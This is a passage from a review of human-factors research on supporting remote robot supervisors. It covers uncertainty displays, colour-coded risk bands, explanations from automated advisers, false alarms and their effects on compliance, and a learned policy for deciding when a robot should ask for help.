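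Fernandes and colleagues scored each choice by its expected payoff as a share of the best possible. By the last round, people with 50-dot plots got about 97% of the best payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a predicted time. Their choices also varied less in quality, so bad choices were rarer. People who saw a cumulative curve, which shows the chance of still catching the bus for each arrival time, did nearly as well.

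Text did less well, and the result depended on which probability the designers had picked. Sentences that gave the time after which the bus had a 60% or a 99% chance of arriving worked fairly well, while the 85% version was hardly better than giving no uncertainty. A single sentence covers only one probability, which may not be the one the reader needs to make the decision. For example, a supervisor who should help when the risk is above 10% cannot tell when to step in if the only message is that the risk has passed 40%.

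The bus passengers did well with cumulative curves, but some of O'Brien and Arkin's participants who had no summary made mistakes with the same kind of graph. The bus passengers had 40 rounds of practice with immediate feedback and read only one curve at a time, whereas O'Brien and Arkin's participants had a tutorial with one example and then had to combine two curves. Supervisors may need a good deal of practice before a detailed picture helps them.

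The bus task resembles remote supervision in that acting early and acting late both had drawbacks, and people chose quickly, finishing the whole experiment in ten minutes on average. But it had no time limit or second task, and people didn't have to work out what was wrong with the bus. Dot plots look most promising for questions about time, such as whether a robot will get across before its battery runs low. For a single probability, such as the chance of a fall, a dot plot only makes the supervisor count dots to get a percentage that could be shown as a number.

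### Reading a display in a hurry

Few experiments have tested displays of uncertainty under a time limit, and most of those used maps. In *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* (2020), 34 volunteers played helicopter pilots and chose among six landing sites in the mountains. On half the maps, black dots covered areas where the true slope might differ from the marked slope by more than five degrees. Half the volunteers had 25 seconds for each map, and the rest had no time limit.

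The volunteers chose a suitable site 89% of the time, and neither the dots nor the time limit changed this significantly. This figure excludes the 10% of choices that people under the limit failed to make in time. But the dots did change which suitable site they chose. The odds of picking a flatter site further from the casualty, rather than a steeper one close by, were almost four times as high on the maps with dots. This caution was reasonable, because a slope marked as acceptable might be too steep, but it would have delayed the rescue.

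People without a time limit spent about four seconds longer on the maps with dots, while people with a limit spent hardly any longer. Those with the limit did not report more stress, so the experiment may not show how people read these maps in an emergency.

This experiment compared one form of display with none. An earlier series of wildfire experiments with 180 people is more useful for judging whether the form itself matters under time pressure. *Evaluating the impact of visualization of risk upon emergency route-planning* (Cheong, Kinkeldey and colleagues, 2019) summarises the series. People looked at the risk of fire in an area and decided whether to stay or leave. With enough time, they did equally well with every form of display. Under time pressure, they did best with a map that used different colours for the levels of risk, while text and simple boundary lines were among the worst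 forms.

Cheong and colleagues asked 58 students to plan routes through a flooded road network using six kinds of risk symbol. Students decided more slowly and chose safer routes with the symbols that were less popular. Cheong and colleagues suggest that people may pay closer attention to maps that take more effort to read. If so, supervisors' preferences are a poor guide to choosing a display, although supervisors may not have the extra seconds needed to read an awkward one.

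Colour can also make people more cautious without making them better informed. *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making* reports that, among 81 people living near a volcano in New Zealand, maps with zones graded from low to high hazard could make the threat seem greater and lead to more cautious decisions under pressure than maps that outlined each hazard separately. In the terms used for supervisors' decisions, this may be a change in bias with no gain in sensitivity.

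Participants in all of the map experiments studied a still map and had no other task. None of the experiments tested whether people notice a changed reading while looking at something else, as a remote supervisor has to.

### Colour bands and the actions behind them

The health-bar pilot by Ramesh and colleagues is much closer to remote supervision. Eight people supervised a simulated wheeled robot while also comparing pairs of 3-D shapes. In one of two runs, a bar on the screen showed the health score described earlier, shading from green (above 0.7) through amber to red (below 0.5).

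| | Without health bar | With health bar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the robot's unhealthy time that people drove by hand | 45% | 65% |
| Share of the run that the robot was unhealthy | 78% | 62% |
| Accuracy on the second task | 94.6% | 90.1% |

Manual driving and accuracy differed significantly, but the time the robot spent unhealthy did not. People finished the course no faster with the bar. They seem to have followed it but done somewhat worse at their other work, perhaps because it gave them one more thing to watch.

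These results are only suggestive because the study had just eight participants, which Ramesh and colleagues call its major limitation. They also used a different arena for each condition, so the arenas may explain some of the differences. They ran 13 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, and neither significant result in the table would remain significant under the strictest correction.

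Participants' comments are more useful for design. One participant mistook the number on the bar for a timer. Another said that red and green showed which way of controlling the robot was better, but amber was confusing because it didn't suggest what to do. Participants could only let the robot drive or drive it themselves, so there was no third action for amber to indicate.

The boundaries between bands also matter. Markus and colleagues gave 104 people, about half of them students, a customer-service task in which an AI system ranked eight possible replies to each email. One group saw the system's score for each reply as a decimal, and the other saw it as a traffic light. For two of the ten emails, the system ranked the right reply second.

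| Scores of the top two replies | Traffic lights | Correct with decimals | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

The red light probably steered people away from the right reply to one email. For the other email, two yellow lights made the replies look equally good, which may have prompted people to read both. The emails also differed in difficulty, and Markus and colleagues could not explain why the groups differed on one email where the system was right. Still, the same colours can plausibly help or mislead, depending on which side of a cut-off a score falls.

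For a supervisor, the natural cut-offs are the risk levels at which the best action changes. In the earlier example, a screen could show green below 4% risk (leave the robot alone), amber between 4% and 20% (send a waypoint) and red above 20% (drive by hand), with the action written beside each colour. The supervisor would not need to remember the thresholds or do any arithmetic, and amber would have a clear meaning. Bands like these may well work better than a precise figure when time is short, there are few possible actions and the stakes stay the same.

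But a risk that climbs from 5% to 19% in a minute stays in the amber band, although the supervisor might want to get ready to drive. A change from 19% to 21% turns the screen red, although the two actions are almost equally good around 20%. With only a colour, a supervisor who can see something the robot has missed, such as water running down the slope, also has no figure to adjust.

The colours also depend on assumptions about losses. The 4% and 20% cut-offs are based on a fall losing 100 points. If the robot has almost finished its mission and a fall would lose only 50, the cut-offs double to 8% and 40%, and a 30% risk calls for a waypoint instead of manual driving. Software that keeps the old cut-offs will show red and prompt the supervisor to drive manually when there is no need. The cut-offs should also change when the link becomes too slow for driving.

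A sensible compromise is to make the action and its colour prominent and put the percentage next to them, with an arrow to show whether it is rising. The action should also appear in words, because some people can't tell red from green. O'Brien and Arkin excluded two of their 45 volunteers after a colour-blindness test. None of these experiments tested such a display on remote supervisors. A colour tied to an action is also a recommendation, and a hurried supervisor may follow it even when it is wrong.

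## Do reasons and recommendations help more than a confidence figure?

In a vehicle experiment, reasons helped people more than confidence labels did. In a search task with a faulty robot, reasons and confidence figures helped about equally. Recommendations also improved decisions, even when the adviser was less accurate than the people it advised. But seeing a machine's reasoning mainly led people to accept more of its good advice. They caught hardly any more of its bad advice, although exposing mistakes is one of the main arguments for showing reasons.

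### Three levels of explanation

The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model sorts what a machine can show its supervisor into three levels, which roughly follow the three levels of situation awareness. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed it for military robots and software. At the debris heap, the robot's messages might look like this:

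| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and plan | "Heading for the chamber beyond the debris. Plan: climb the left side." |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | "The right side is quicker, but the gap there is 60 cm wide and the robot needs 70 cm." |
| 3 | Projected outcome and its uncertainty | "Should be across in two minutes. Chance of getting stuck: 20%, or anywhere from 10% to 35%, because dust hides part of the slope." |

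A confidence report is one part of level 3 and leaves out the reasoning in level 2.

Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, a message may need only the plan and the projected outcome rather than all three levels. They also don't expect more transparency to increase trust, because a supervisor who can see that a robot is unreliable should trust it less.

### How an error shows up on the screen

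Most of the experiments on reasons use the task described earlier, in which students choose between two uninhabited vehicles with the help of an automated adviser. Each mission assigns percentage weights to travel time, fuel use and detectability. The map shows four conditions, such as rain or traffic, and only those on a vehicle's route matter.

Suppose travel time carries 80% of the weight in choosing a vehicle. Vehicle 1 would take 20 minutes and Vehicle 2 24. But rain on Vehicle 1's route adds eight minutes, so Vehicle 2 is the better choice. An adviser that overlooks the rain will recommend Vehicle 1.

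With the basic display, a student has to notice the rain, check which vehicle's route it is on and do the sum. The display with reasoning adds a bar chart for each criterion. Symbols above each bar show which conditions the adviser took into account and how much it added or subtracted for each. Here the bar for Vehicle 1 would read 20 minutes with no rain symbol above it, so a student who sees rain on the map can tell that the adviser left it out.

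A confidence label can't point to an error in this way, so reasons had a better chance than labels of improving sensitivity.

Advice can be right even when the calculation behind it contains a mistake. Tatasciore and colleagues put a harmless mistake into the adviser's calculation in 10% of the missions where the advice was right. A student who rejected the advice on seeing any mistake would have been wrong in those missions.

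The bars showed calculated scores rather than probabilities, so these experiments test whether showing a machine's reasoning helps. They provide little evidence about the uncertainty that belongs to level 3.

### More good advice accepted

In the 2024 experiment, each of the 131 students completed 100 missions with the basic display and 100 with the reasoning. These are the averages with and without confidence labels combined:

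| | Basic display | Display with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

(One table in the paper prints the two hit rates the wrong way round.)

Every difference was significant except the one in correct rejections. Across 100 missions, the reasoning led students to accept about four more good recommendations but to catch almost no more bad ones. This gain was larger than the one from the confidence labels, which was about one percentage point and not significant.

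The students may have used the bars mainly to confirm good advice. Someone who doubts a correct recommendation can compare the calculation with the map, see that they match and accept it. This is quicker than repeating the whole calculation, which would also explain why the students saved one second on each mission. The idea that reasons expose errors doesn't fit these results, because it predicts that people will reject more bad advice.

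The change in bias probably masked some improvement in spotting errors. If sensitivity had risen to 2.15 while bias stayed at −0.25, signal detection theory implies that the students would have rejected about 80% of the wrong advice. With their actual bias, the same calculation gives about 75%, which differs slightly from the observed 73% because it uses averages across students. The reasoning seems to have made errors easier to see but also made students more willing to agree.

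The students may have been right to agree more. When 75% of the advice is right and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best bias at this sensitivity is about −0.51, so the students were still slightly too wary. Where following bad advice is worse than rejecting good advice, the extra readiness to agree could be harmful.

### Advisers with different records

An adviser's track record affects how people use its reasons. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people, mostly students, an adviser that was reliable in either 65% or 90% of 120 missions. They counted the adviser as reliable in a mission only if both its recommendation and the information behind it were correct. Participants were not told these percentages. One group read that the adviser was "only reasonably reliable",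 and the other that it was highly reliable but not perfect.

Half of each group saw only the adviser's final scores for each vehicle, while the other half also saw how it had calculated them. Participants chose a vehicle and judged whether the adviser's information was accurate. Accepting good advice counted as a hit only if they also judged the information correctly, so the experiment comes closer than most to testing whether people understood why they agreed.

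The hit rate was 94% with the full working and 88% with the scores alone. People who saw only the scores had significantly fewer hits with the less reliable adviser than with the more reliable one, but the adviser's reliability made no significant difference to hits when people saw the full working. The working apparently helped people recognise good advice even from an adviser with a poor record.

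Seeing the full working did not help people catch a good adviser's rare errors. They rejected 65% of the more reliable adviser's wrong advice with the full working and 67% with the scores alone. With the full working, they rejected 76% of the less reliable adviser's wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people checked the more reliable adviser's working less carefully, but they did not track where anyone looked. The figures for the more reliable adviser are also rough, because each person had at most 12 wrong recommendations to catch.

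The same problem could arise with a robot that has crossed 50 heaps of debris safely. The reasons on the screen may show that it has misjudged the next gap, but by then its supervisor may have stopped reading them.

### Advice, information or both

The adviser in these experiments always recommended a vehicle, so the benefit of its reasons might depend on being paired with a recommendation. Some researchers would leave the recommendation out, arguing that people examine information more carefully when they have to reach their own conclusion, and that a ready-made answer encourages over-reliance.

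Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students. Each student completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group saw no added information, another saw the system's final scores, and a third saw those scores and how the system calculated them.

Students chose the right vehicle 89% of the time with recommendations and 85% without, and they were about a second faster with them. The recommendations alone were right only 82.5% of the time. Students with recommendations could do better than either alone because the two made different mistakes. The recommendations did not account for conditions on the map, while students could misjudge a difficult comparison that the recommendations got right.

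Added information significantly improved students' accuracy when they also had a recommendation, by roughly four or five percentage points, to 91%. Without a recommendation, it made no significant difference. But the two effects did not differ significantly from each other (*p* = 0.28). The gap between them could easily be due to chance, so these results don't establish that information helps only alongside a recommendation.

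The results gave some support to the idea that people look more carefully when they have no advice. Students correctly judged whether the system's information was accurate in 94% of missions without recommendations and 93% with them. The difference was statistically significant but too small to justify withholding useful advice.

The kind of information also affected how long students took:

| Added information | Average time for a correct decision |
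|---|---|
| None | 14.2 seconds |
| Final scores only | 19.9 seconds |
| Scores with the working | 15.7 seconds |

A bare score may be slow to use because students can check it only by redoing the calculation. When the working is on the screen, they only have to look for a missing symbol or a wrong number. The comparison with no added information is not quite fair, because students who had information also had to judge whether it was accurate, and probably did some of that checking before they chose a vehicle. But both groups with information had to make that judgment, and the group that saw more information was four seconds faster.

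This suggests that a robot should show the measurement behind a conclusion as well as the conclusion. If the display reads "Right side: 60 cm gap, 70 cm needed" instead of "Right side: poor", the supervisor can check the measurement against the camera picture, which might show that one edge of the gap is only a patch of dust.

### Letting people choose how much to see

People might study reasons more closely when they have asked for them. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments on the vehicle task, with an adviser that was right 80% of the time. Each student completed 50 missions with the basic display, 50 with the reasoning, and 50 in which they could choose whether to see the reasoning.

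In the first experiment, 73 students looked at each mission for six seconds and rated its difficulty. In missions that let them choose a display, they then picked the one with the reasoning 39% of the time. In the second experiment, 88 students began with the basic display and could add the reasoning with one click. They added it in 43% of missions, and 21 students never added it.

Students in the first experiment asked for the reasoning more often when a mission looked difficult. They did not ask significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus (40% of high-risk missions versus 37% of low-risk ones). Being able to choose whether to see the reasoning did not improve accuracy compared with always or never seeing it, and in the first experiment it also increased workload.

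This may be because people can see when a mission is difficult but not when the adviser has made a mistake. If a mission looks easy and the adviser has missed the rain, a student has no reason to open the chart. A low confidence rating could in principle prompt the student to open it, but in the 2024 experiment the reasoning was no more useful when the adviser reported lower confidence.

Even the fixed displays gave weaker results here than in earlier work. Always showing the reasoning raised hits in both experiments, but did not significantly raise sensitivity overall in either. In the second experiment, the display made no difference in the first 50 missions, but in the last 50, students who saw the reasoning had more hits, had higher sensitivity and decided faster than those with the basic display. People may need a lot of practice before they can use a chart like this quickly.

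The team then pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones from the same research group. On average, showing the reasoning increased hits and sensitivity, saved time, lowered workload and made people more willing to agree. It did not increase correct rejections. The 2024 pattern was therefore not a chance result from one sample, but nearly all the evidence for it comes from students doing versions of one task.

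### Explanations from a faulty robot

Reasons did help people deal with wrong advice in a simulated search by Wang, Pynadath and Hill. They describe the work in two papers with overlapping data, Wang, Pynadath and Hill, in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, and Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*. (A POMDP is a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true state of the world is uncertain.)

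People recruited online worked with a robot on three missions, each with eight buildings to search. The robot scanned each building for chemical weapons and armed gunmen and declared it safe or dangerous. The person then went in with or without protective gear. Putting the gear on and taking it off took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team then had to restart its search of the town.

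For some people the robot was always right. For others its camera failed to detect gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. The results with the faulty robot depended on what it reported besides its verdict:

| Report | Successful missions | Correct decisions about gear |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 52% | 72% |
| Verdict, chemical sensor and camera | 43% | 74% |
| Verdict, chemical sensor, camera and microphone | 94% | 87% |
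| Verdict and confidence, such as "78% confident" | 97% | 92% |

The readings from the camera and chemical sensor did not help, because the chemical sensor could not show whether the camera had missed a gunman. But when the microphone picked up a hostile conversation in a building where the camera had detected nobody, people had grounds to distrust the camera and put on the gear. A reason is much more useful when people can check it against something else, as students in the vehicle task could check the adviser's bars against the map.

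Confidence worked about as well as the three readings, with no significant difference between them. The robot calculated its confidence from all its sensors, so the figure fell when the microphone and camera disagreed, giving people the result of the same cross-check in a single number. In the vehicle task, the researchers assigned the labels at random within fixed limits, and students could already see all the facts. This difference may explain why confidence did as well as reasons here but not in the vehicle task.

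A confidence figure can't show which sensor is broken, a disadvantage that the scores don't capture. People who saw the figure still felt they understood the robot's decisions almost as well as people who saw the readings (5.5 and 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7). A supervisor who only has to decide about protective gear can manage without knowing which sensor is broken, but one who could switch to another camera or send a second robot would be better off knowing that the camera is the problem.

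When the robot was always right, none of the explanations made a significant difference. People who saw its confidence followed 88% of its verdicts, and people who saw only the verdicts followed 93%. This gap could be due to chance, but a correct robot that reports 78% confidence may well give people a reason to ignore it.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The groups had about 20 to 30 people each, and Wang and colleagues added the microphone and confidence reports in a second round, after the two-sensor report had failed. They also removed some sentences about protective gear from the new reports, so the microphone was not the only change. In the 2016 paper, all 18 people whose data were incomplete had been in groups with explanations. If the less patient people dropped out of those groups, those who remained may have been more careful than average.

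### Where reasons did not help

The vehicle and search tasks both ask people to respond to a proposal. Remote supervisors also have to watch a robot that is already acting and decide when to step in. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments published up to January 2021 and separates these kinds of work:

| Person's job | Experiments | Overall pattern with more transparency |
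|---|---|---|
| Respond to proposals | 6 | Better decisions in most, no added workload, mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Better awareness and performance in most, with exceptions |
| Monitor only | 6 | No clear benefit |

Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, and the samples ranged from 10 people to 176. All the experiments compared less information with more, adding it in steps, so they offer little evidence on whether a hurried supervisor could manage with just the plan and projected outcome, without the reasoning, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

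One exception was an experiment by Guznov and colleagues in which people supervised a simple robot in a maze. Adding the purpose of each move to the robot's text messages raised workload without improving awareness or performance. Gegoff and colleagues think their displays lowered workload because they used symbols and bars, which are quicker to read than sentences.

According to Tatasciore and colleagues, a 2021 vehicle experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues found that people who saw more of the adviser's reasoning accepted more of its wrong advice and became worse at telling right advice from wrong. The review seems to contradict this, since it cites the same paper but reports that no study found a decline in decision accuracy. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different measures. When most advice is right, people who agree more readily can keep the same overall accuracy while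 catching fewer errors.

Some of the most relevant evidence for supervisors comes from three experiments the review describes, in which Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed nuclear control-room operators. In the first two, the screens showed the automation's activity beside the relevant equipment, and operators also had other displays and spoken messages. They responded faster to faults, detected more of them and reported less workload. In the third, a single automated system started up the whole plant, and its activities appeared on separate displays. Operators did no better at reaching their goals, and they noticed fewer problems in the plant itself.

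Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant, and that operators could not keep up with both. The third experiment also used a different kind of automation, so the layout may not be the whole explanation. But a remote supervisor must also divide attention between reading the robot's reasons and watching the tunnel, so a note about a 60 cm gap is probably safer on the map, at the gap, than in a separate panel.

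## When should the robot interrupt its supervisor?

A robot should interrupt when it probably can't solve a problem alone and the supervisor probably can. An alarm set to a risk score threshold often goes off when neither is true. Trouble is rare, so even a good detector raises more false alarms than real ones.

Suppose a robot gets into trouble in 2% of one-minute windows. Its detector catches 90% of the trouble and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other windows. A person supervising ten such robots for an hour covers 600 windows, which on average look like this:

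| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12 |
| No trouble | 29.4 | 558.6 | 588 |
| Total | 40.2 | 559.8 | 600 |

An alert arrives every 90 seconds, or 40 times an hour. Only about 11 of those 40 alerts are real, a positive predictive value of 27%. The absence of an alert is correct 99.8% of the time, which is the negative predictive value.

As the robot runs into trouble less often, a larger share of its alerts are false. If trouble arises in 10% of windows, 67% of the alerts are real. If it arises in only 0.5%, the same detector still raises about 30 false alarms an hour but fewer than three real alerts, so only 8% of the alerts are real. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even a very sensitive detector with a very strict threshold can produce mostly false warnings.

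*Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, a study of warnings for drivers, notes that the earlier a warning comes, the more likely the danger is to disappear before it reaches the driver. A robot that slows down at a heap of debris often finds its own way round. If it calls for help as soon as it slows, many of its calls will be unnecessary, but if it waits until it is clearly stuck, the supervisor will have less time to act.

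### What false alarms and misses do to people

Researchers who study alarms distinguish between compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which here means only leaving things alone while the alarm is silent. Meyer (2001) suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. If an alarm never misses anything, its user has no reason to keep checking while it is silent, however many false alarms it raises.

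*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared the effects of false alarms and missed failures in an experiment with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching for system failures on a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. Failures occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught every failure but also raised 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm missed 32 failures but raised no false alarms. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

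| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond to a failure that set off the alarm | 0.91 s | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

(The group without an alarm had nothing to respond to except the gauge, so its time comes from the matching trials.)

The students with false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a real alarm as those with the perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. They still responded to 93% of the real alarms, so the main effect was delay. Their sensitivity was also significantly worse than that of students with no alarm.

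As expected, students whose alarm missed some failures responded immediately when it sounded, but they also kept watching the gauge, which took attention away from the joystick task. They caught 95% of the failures the alarm missed.

Surprisingly, false alarms also made people watch the gauge when the alarm was silent. Before any alarm or failure in a trial, the average joystick error was 243 with the false-alarm system and 182 with the one that missed failures, although this difference was not significant. It was around 100 to 130 in the other two groups. Dixon and colleagues suggest three reasons. The extra sounds may be distracting in themselves. A false alarm is also more obvious than a miss, so it may damage trust in the whole system. People may also look at the gauge in advance so that they can judge the next alarm faster. They report that false alarms also drew people's gaze towards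 the gauges in the eye-tracking data from Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*.

These results don't prove that designers should always prefer misses to false alarms. Each group had only seven or eight usable participants, and the faulty alarms were wrong in 40% of trials. A missed failure also did no lasting damage in this experiment, whereas in real use a missed warning might mean losing a robot. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested student pilots with traffic alerts and favoured tolerating some false alarms.

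### When people ignore alerts, and when they check them

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on how many false alarms it takes before people stop responding. In a simulated chemical plant, 256 students did sums to order chemicals while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. A red light meant that a container needed rework. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the red lights were correct, and the students knew the figure for their own system.

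In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was right. By the second half, those whose alarms were right 10% of the time responded to only 16% of them, while those whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time responded to nearly all. Individual students varied widely. Of the 35 whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

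Students were often right to ignore the alarms. They lost two points for either reworking a good container or passing a bad one, so the best policy was to ignore any alarm that was right less than half the time. For a remote supervisor, a missed fall is usually far worse than an unnecessary look. If the threshold for stepping in is 10%, as in the earlier example, a supervisor should act on alerts that are right 27% of the time, but may learn from false alarms not to. Manzey and colleagues report that in the experiment by Getty and colleagues, people responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were real but slowly when only 25% were.

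The link between false alarms and ignored alerts doesn't appear in every experiment. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people looking for hazards in road scenes ignored both reliable and unreliable warning sounds. The paper also cites driving simulator studies in which people complied about equally often despite different false alarm rates.

In the second plant experiment, 80 students could check the evidence behind an alarm. Each check took about eight seconds and kept them from their sums. Hardly anyone ignored the alarms now. Even when only 10% of alarms were right, students checked almost all of them and made the correct decision 98% of the time. Students whose alarms were 90% right made the correct decision 87% of the time, because they accepted many alarms without checking.

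This checking took time from the other task. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, students completed about a fifth fewer orders than the equivalent groups in the first experiment. In a third experiment, each check took about 14 seconds, yet only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. Adding another task in the fourth experiment did affect how people responded, so busy supervisors may be less conscientious than these students.

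A robot's alert should therefore include evidence, such as the camera picture from the moment it went off. But if each check takes 14 seconds, 40 alerts an hour would take more than nine minutes, about seven of them spent on false alarms. Working out why a robot has stopped in a tunnel would usually take longer than 14 seconds.

Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms made people distrust silence, which seems to contradict the joystick experiment. But the studies measured different things. Joystick errors can reveal a brief glance at the gauge, while the plant experiments recorded only deliberate clicks. In the plant experiments, the groups with the most false alarms also had the fewest misses, so the design could not cleanly separate the effects of the two. Misses did affect how often students checked during silence. When they could check, they did so significantly more often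 if 93% of the green lights were right than if 98% were.

### Graded alarms and stricter alarms

An alarm can also indicate how likely the danger is. A graded alarm shows yellow when there might be a problem and red when there almost certainly is one. The supervisor sees this confidence level only when the system detects a possible problem.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) compared three alarm systems in the same simulated plant. The 44 students who took part could not check the alarms. All three systems used the same detector and raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, and 43% of the alerts were right. The systems differed only in how they divided the alerts into colours.

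| System | Alerts | Share that were right | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 68 red | 43% | 38 |
| Two levels | 16 red | 88% | 16 |
| | 52 yellow | 29% | 12 |
| Three levels | 16 red | 88% | 16 |
| | 18 amber | 50% | 12 |
| | 34 yellow | 18% | 1 |

People made significantly fewer wrong decisions with two levels than with one, and fewer still with three. The improvement came from less unnecessary rework, and the number of faulty containers they let through did not change significantly.

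Based on the response counts, if people picked at random among alerts of the same colour, a single red light would lead to about 22 unnecessary actions and 13 missed faults. Two levels would lead to ten unnecessary actions but still 12 missed faults, because people ignored most of the yellow alerts, and more than a quarter of those were real. Three levels would lead to about nine of each. A robot's supervisor who learns to ignore yellow alerts could miss real trouble in the same way.

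In an earlier experiment, *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) found that a graded alarm also improved trust and performance on the second task. People responded to 99% of its red alerts and 31% of its yellow ones, compared with about 70% of alerts from the ungraded alarm. They did best with a graded alarm whose alerts they could check. In the later experiment, the grades didn't affect performance on the second task, perhaps because people already ignored almost half of the ungraded alerts.

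Graded alarms did not help in other experiments. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from adding a level to their traffic alerts, and *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* found no benefit from graded alarms when checking an alert took more effort.

A simpler remedy is to raise fewer alerts. The students with three levels had treated yellow almost like green, so their alarm may have worked like an ungraded one with a stricter threshold. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this idea in *Do we really need more stages?* Both the three-level alarm and a strict ungraded one helped people tell real problems from false alarms better than an ungraded one with a loose threshold did. Although the strict alarm missed more problems, it left the fewest unaddressed of any system they tried, presumably because people took it seriously when it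 went off.

Suppose a stricter threshold for the ten robots lowers the share of trouble the detector catches from 90% to 75%, while the detector stays equally good at telling trouble from safe operation. False alarms fall from 5% of safe windows to about 1.2%. The supervisor gets 16 alerts an hour instead of 40, with nine of them real instead of 11. If the supervisor used to act on fewer than five in six of the 40 alerts, they will deal with more trouble than before by acting on all 16. But the detector now misses three problems an hour instead of one, and the supervisor may not discover them until it is too late.

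### Learning when help will be useful

A stricter threshold removes alerts about less likely trouble, but some remaining alerts will still be about problems the supervisor can't fix. The robot may also recover before anyone responds. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained an alert policy that accounts for both possibilities.

The policy is a neural network that decides at each moment whether the robot should carry on or request help. It takes in the robot's recent movement, the area it has explored, the time since its last alert and local maps of the ground around it. From these, the network learns to predict two things:

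- An autonomy score estimates how much progress the robot will make if it carries on alone.
- A helpfulness score estimates how much progress will follow if a person steps in.

These two scores correspond roughly to *p*, the chance of failure without help, and *e*, the share of failures that help averts, in the rule for stepping in. Training the network to predict the scores affects what it learns from its data, but the scores don't trigger alerts directly. A third output estimates the long-term value of alerting and of carrying on.

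Jiang and colleagues trained the network on 134 simulated exploration runs from the earlier waypoint study with 27 people, together with simulated interventions based on those people's behaviour. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns which choices lead to higher rewards. It works from the recorded runs, so nobody had to answer thousands of practice alerts. The rewards were as follows:

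- Exploring new ground earns 1 point, and a step without progress loses 1.
- An alert earns between 6 and 11 points if a person steps in and the robot then makes progress. It loses 1 point if the robot makes none.
- If nobody responds, the alert loses 1 point when the robot recovers alone and earns 1 when it stays stuck.

A robot that makes progress after an intervention might have recovered without it, so the team replayed 40 situations in simulation with and without the intervention. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0).

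They then compared the policy with three alternatives on new simulated maps. The simplest was a fixed rule that raised an alert when the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The second used only the two scores and requested help when predicted progress was low and predicted helpfulness was high enough. The third was LinUCB, a standard learning method that judges each decision separately, without planning ahead.

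| Alert method | Area explored, expert-like help | Area explored, novice-like help |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 199 m² | 190 m² |
| Two scores only | 219 m² | 205 m² |
| LinUCB | 224 m² | 206 m² |
| Full policy | 232 m² | 217 m² |

The full policy did significantly better than each alternative. But the simpler learned methods achieved much of the gain over the fixed rule, so a team without the data or skills for reinforcement learning might still benefit from estimating the two scores. Unlike real supervisors, the simulated ones answered every alert immediately.

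### The trial with a real robot

Jiang and colleagues next recruited 20 people, mostly novices, to supervise Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order, one without alerts, one with the fixed rule and one with the learned policy. They could place waypoints to help the robot. Throughout each session, they also had to accept or reject the robot's labels for pictures of objects it had detected.

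| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts that succeeded | – | 0.47 | 0.63 |
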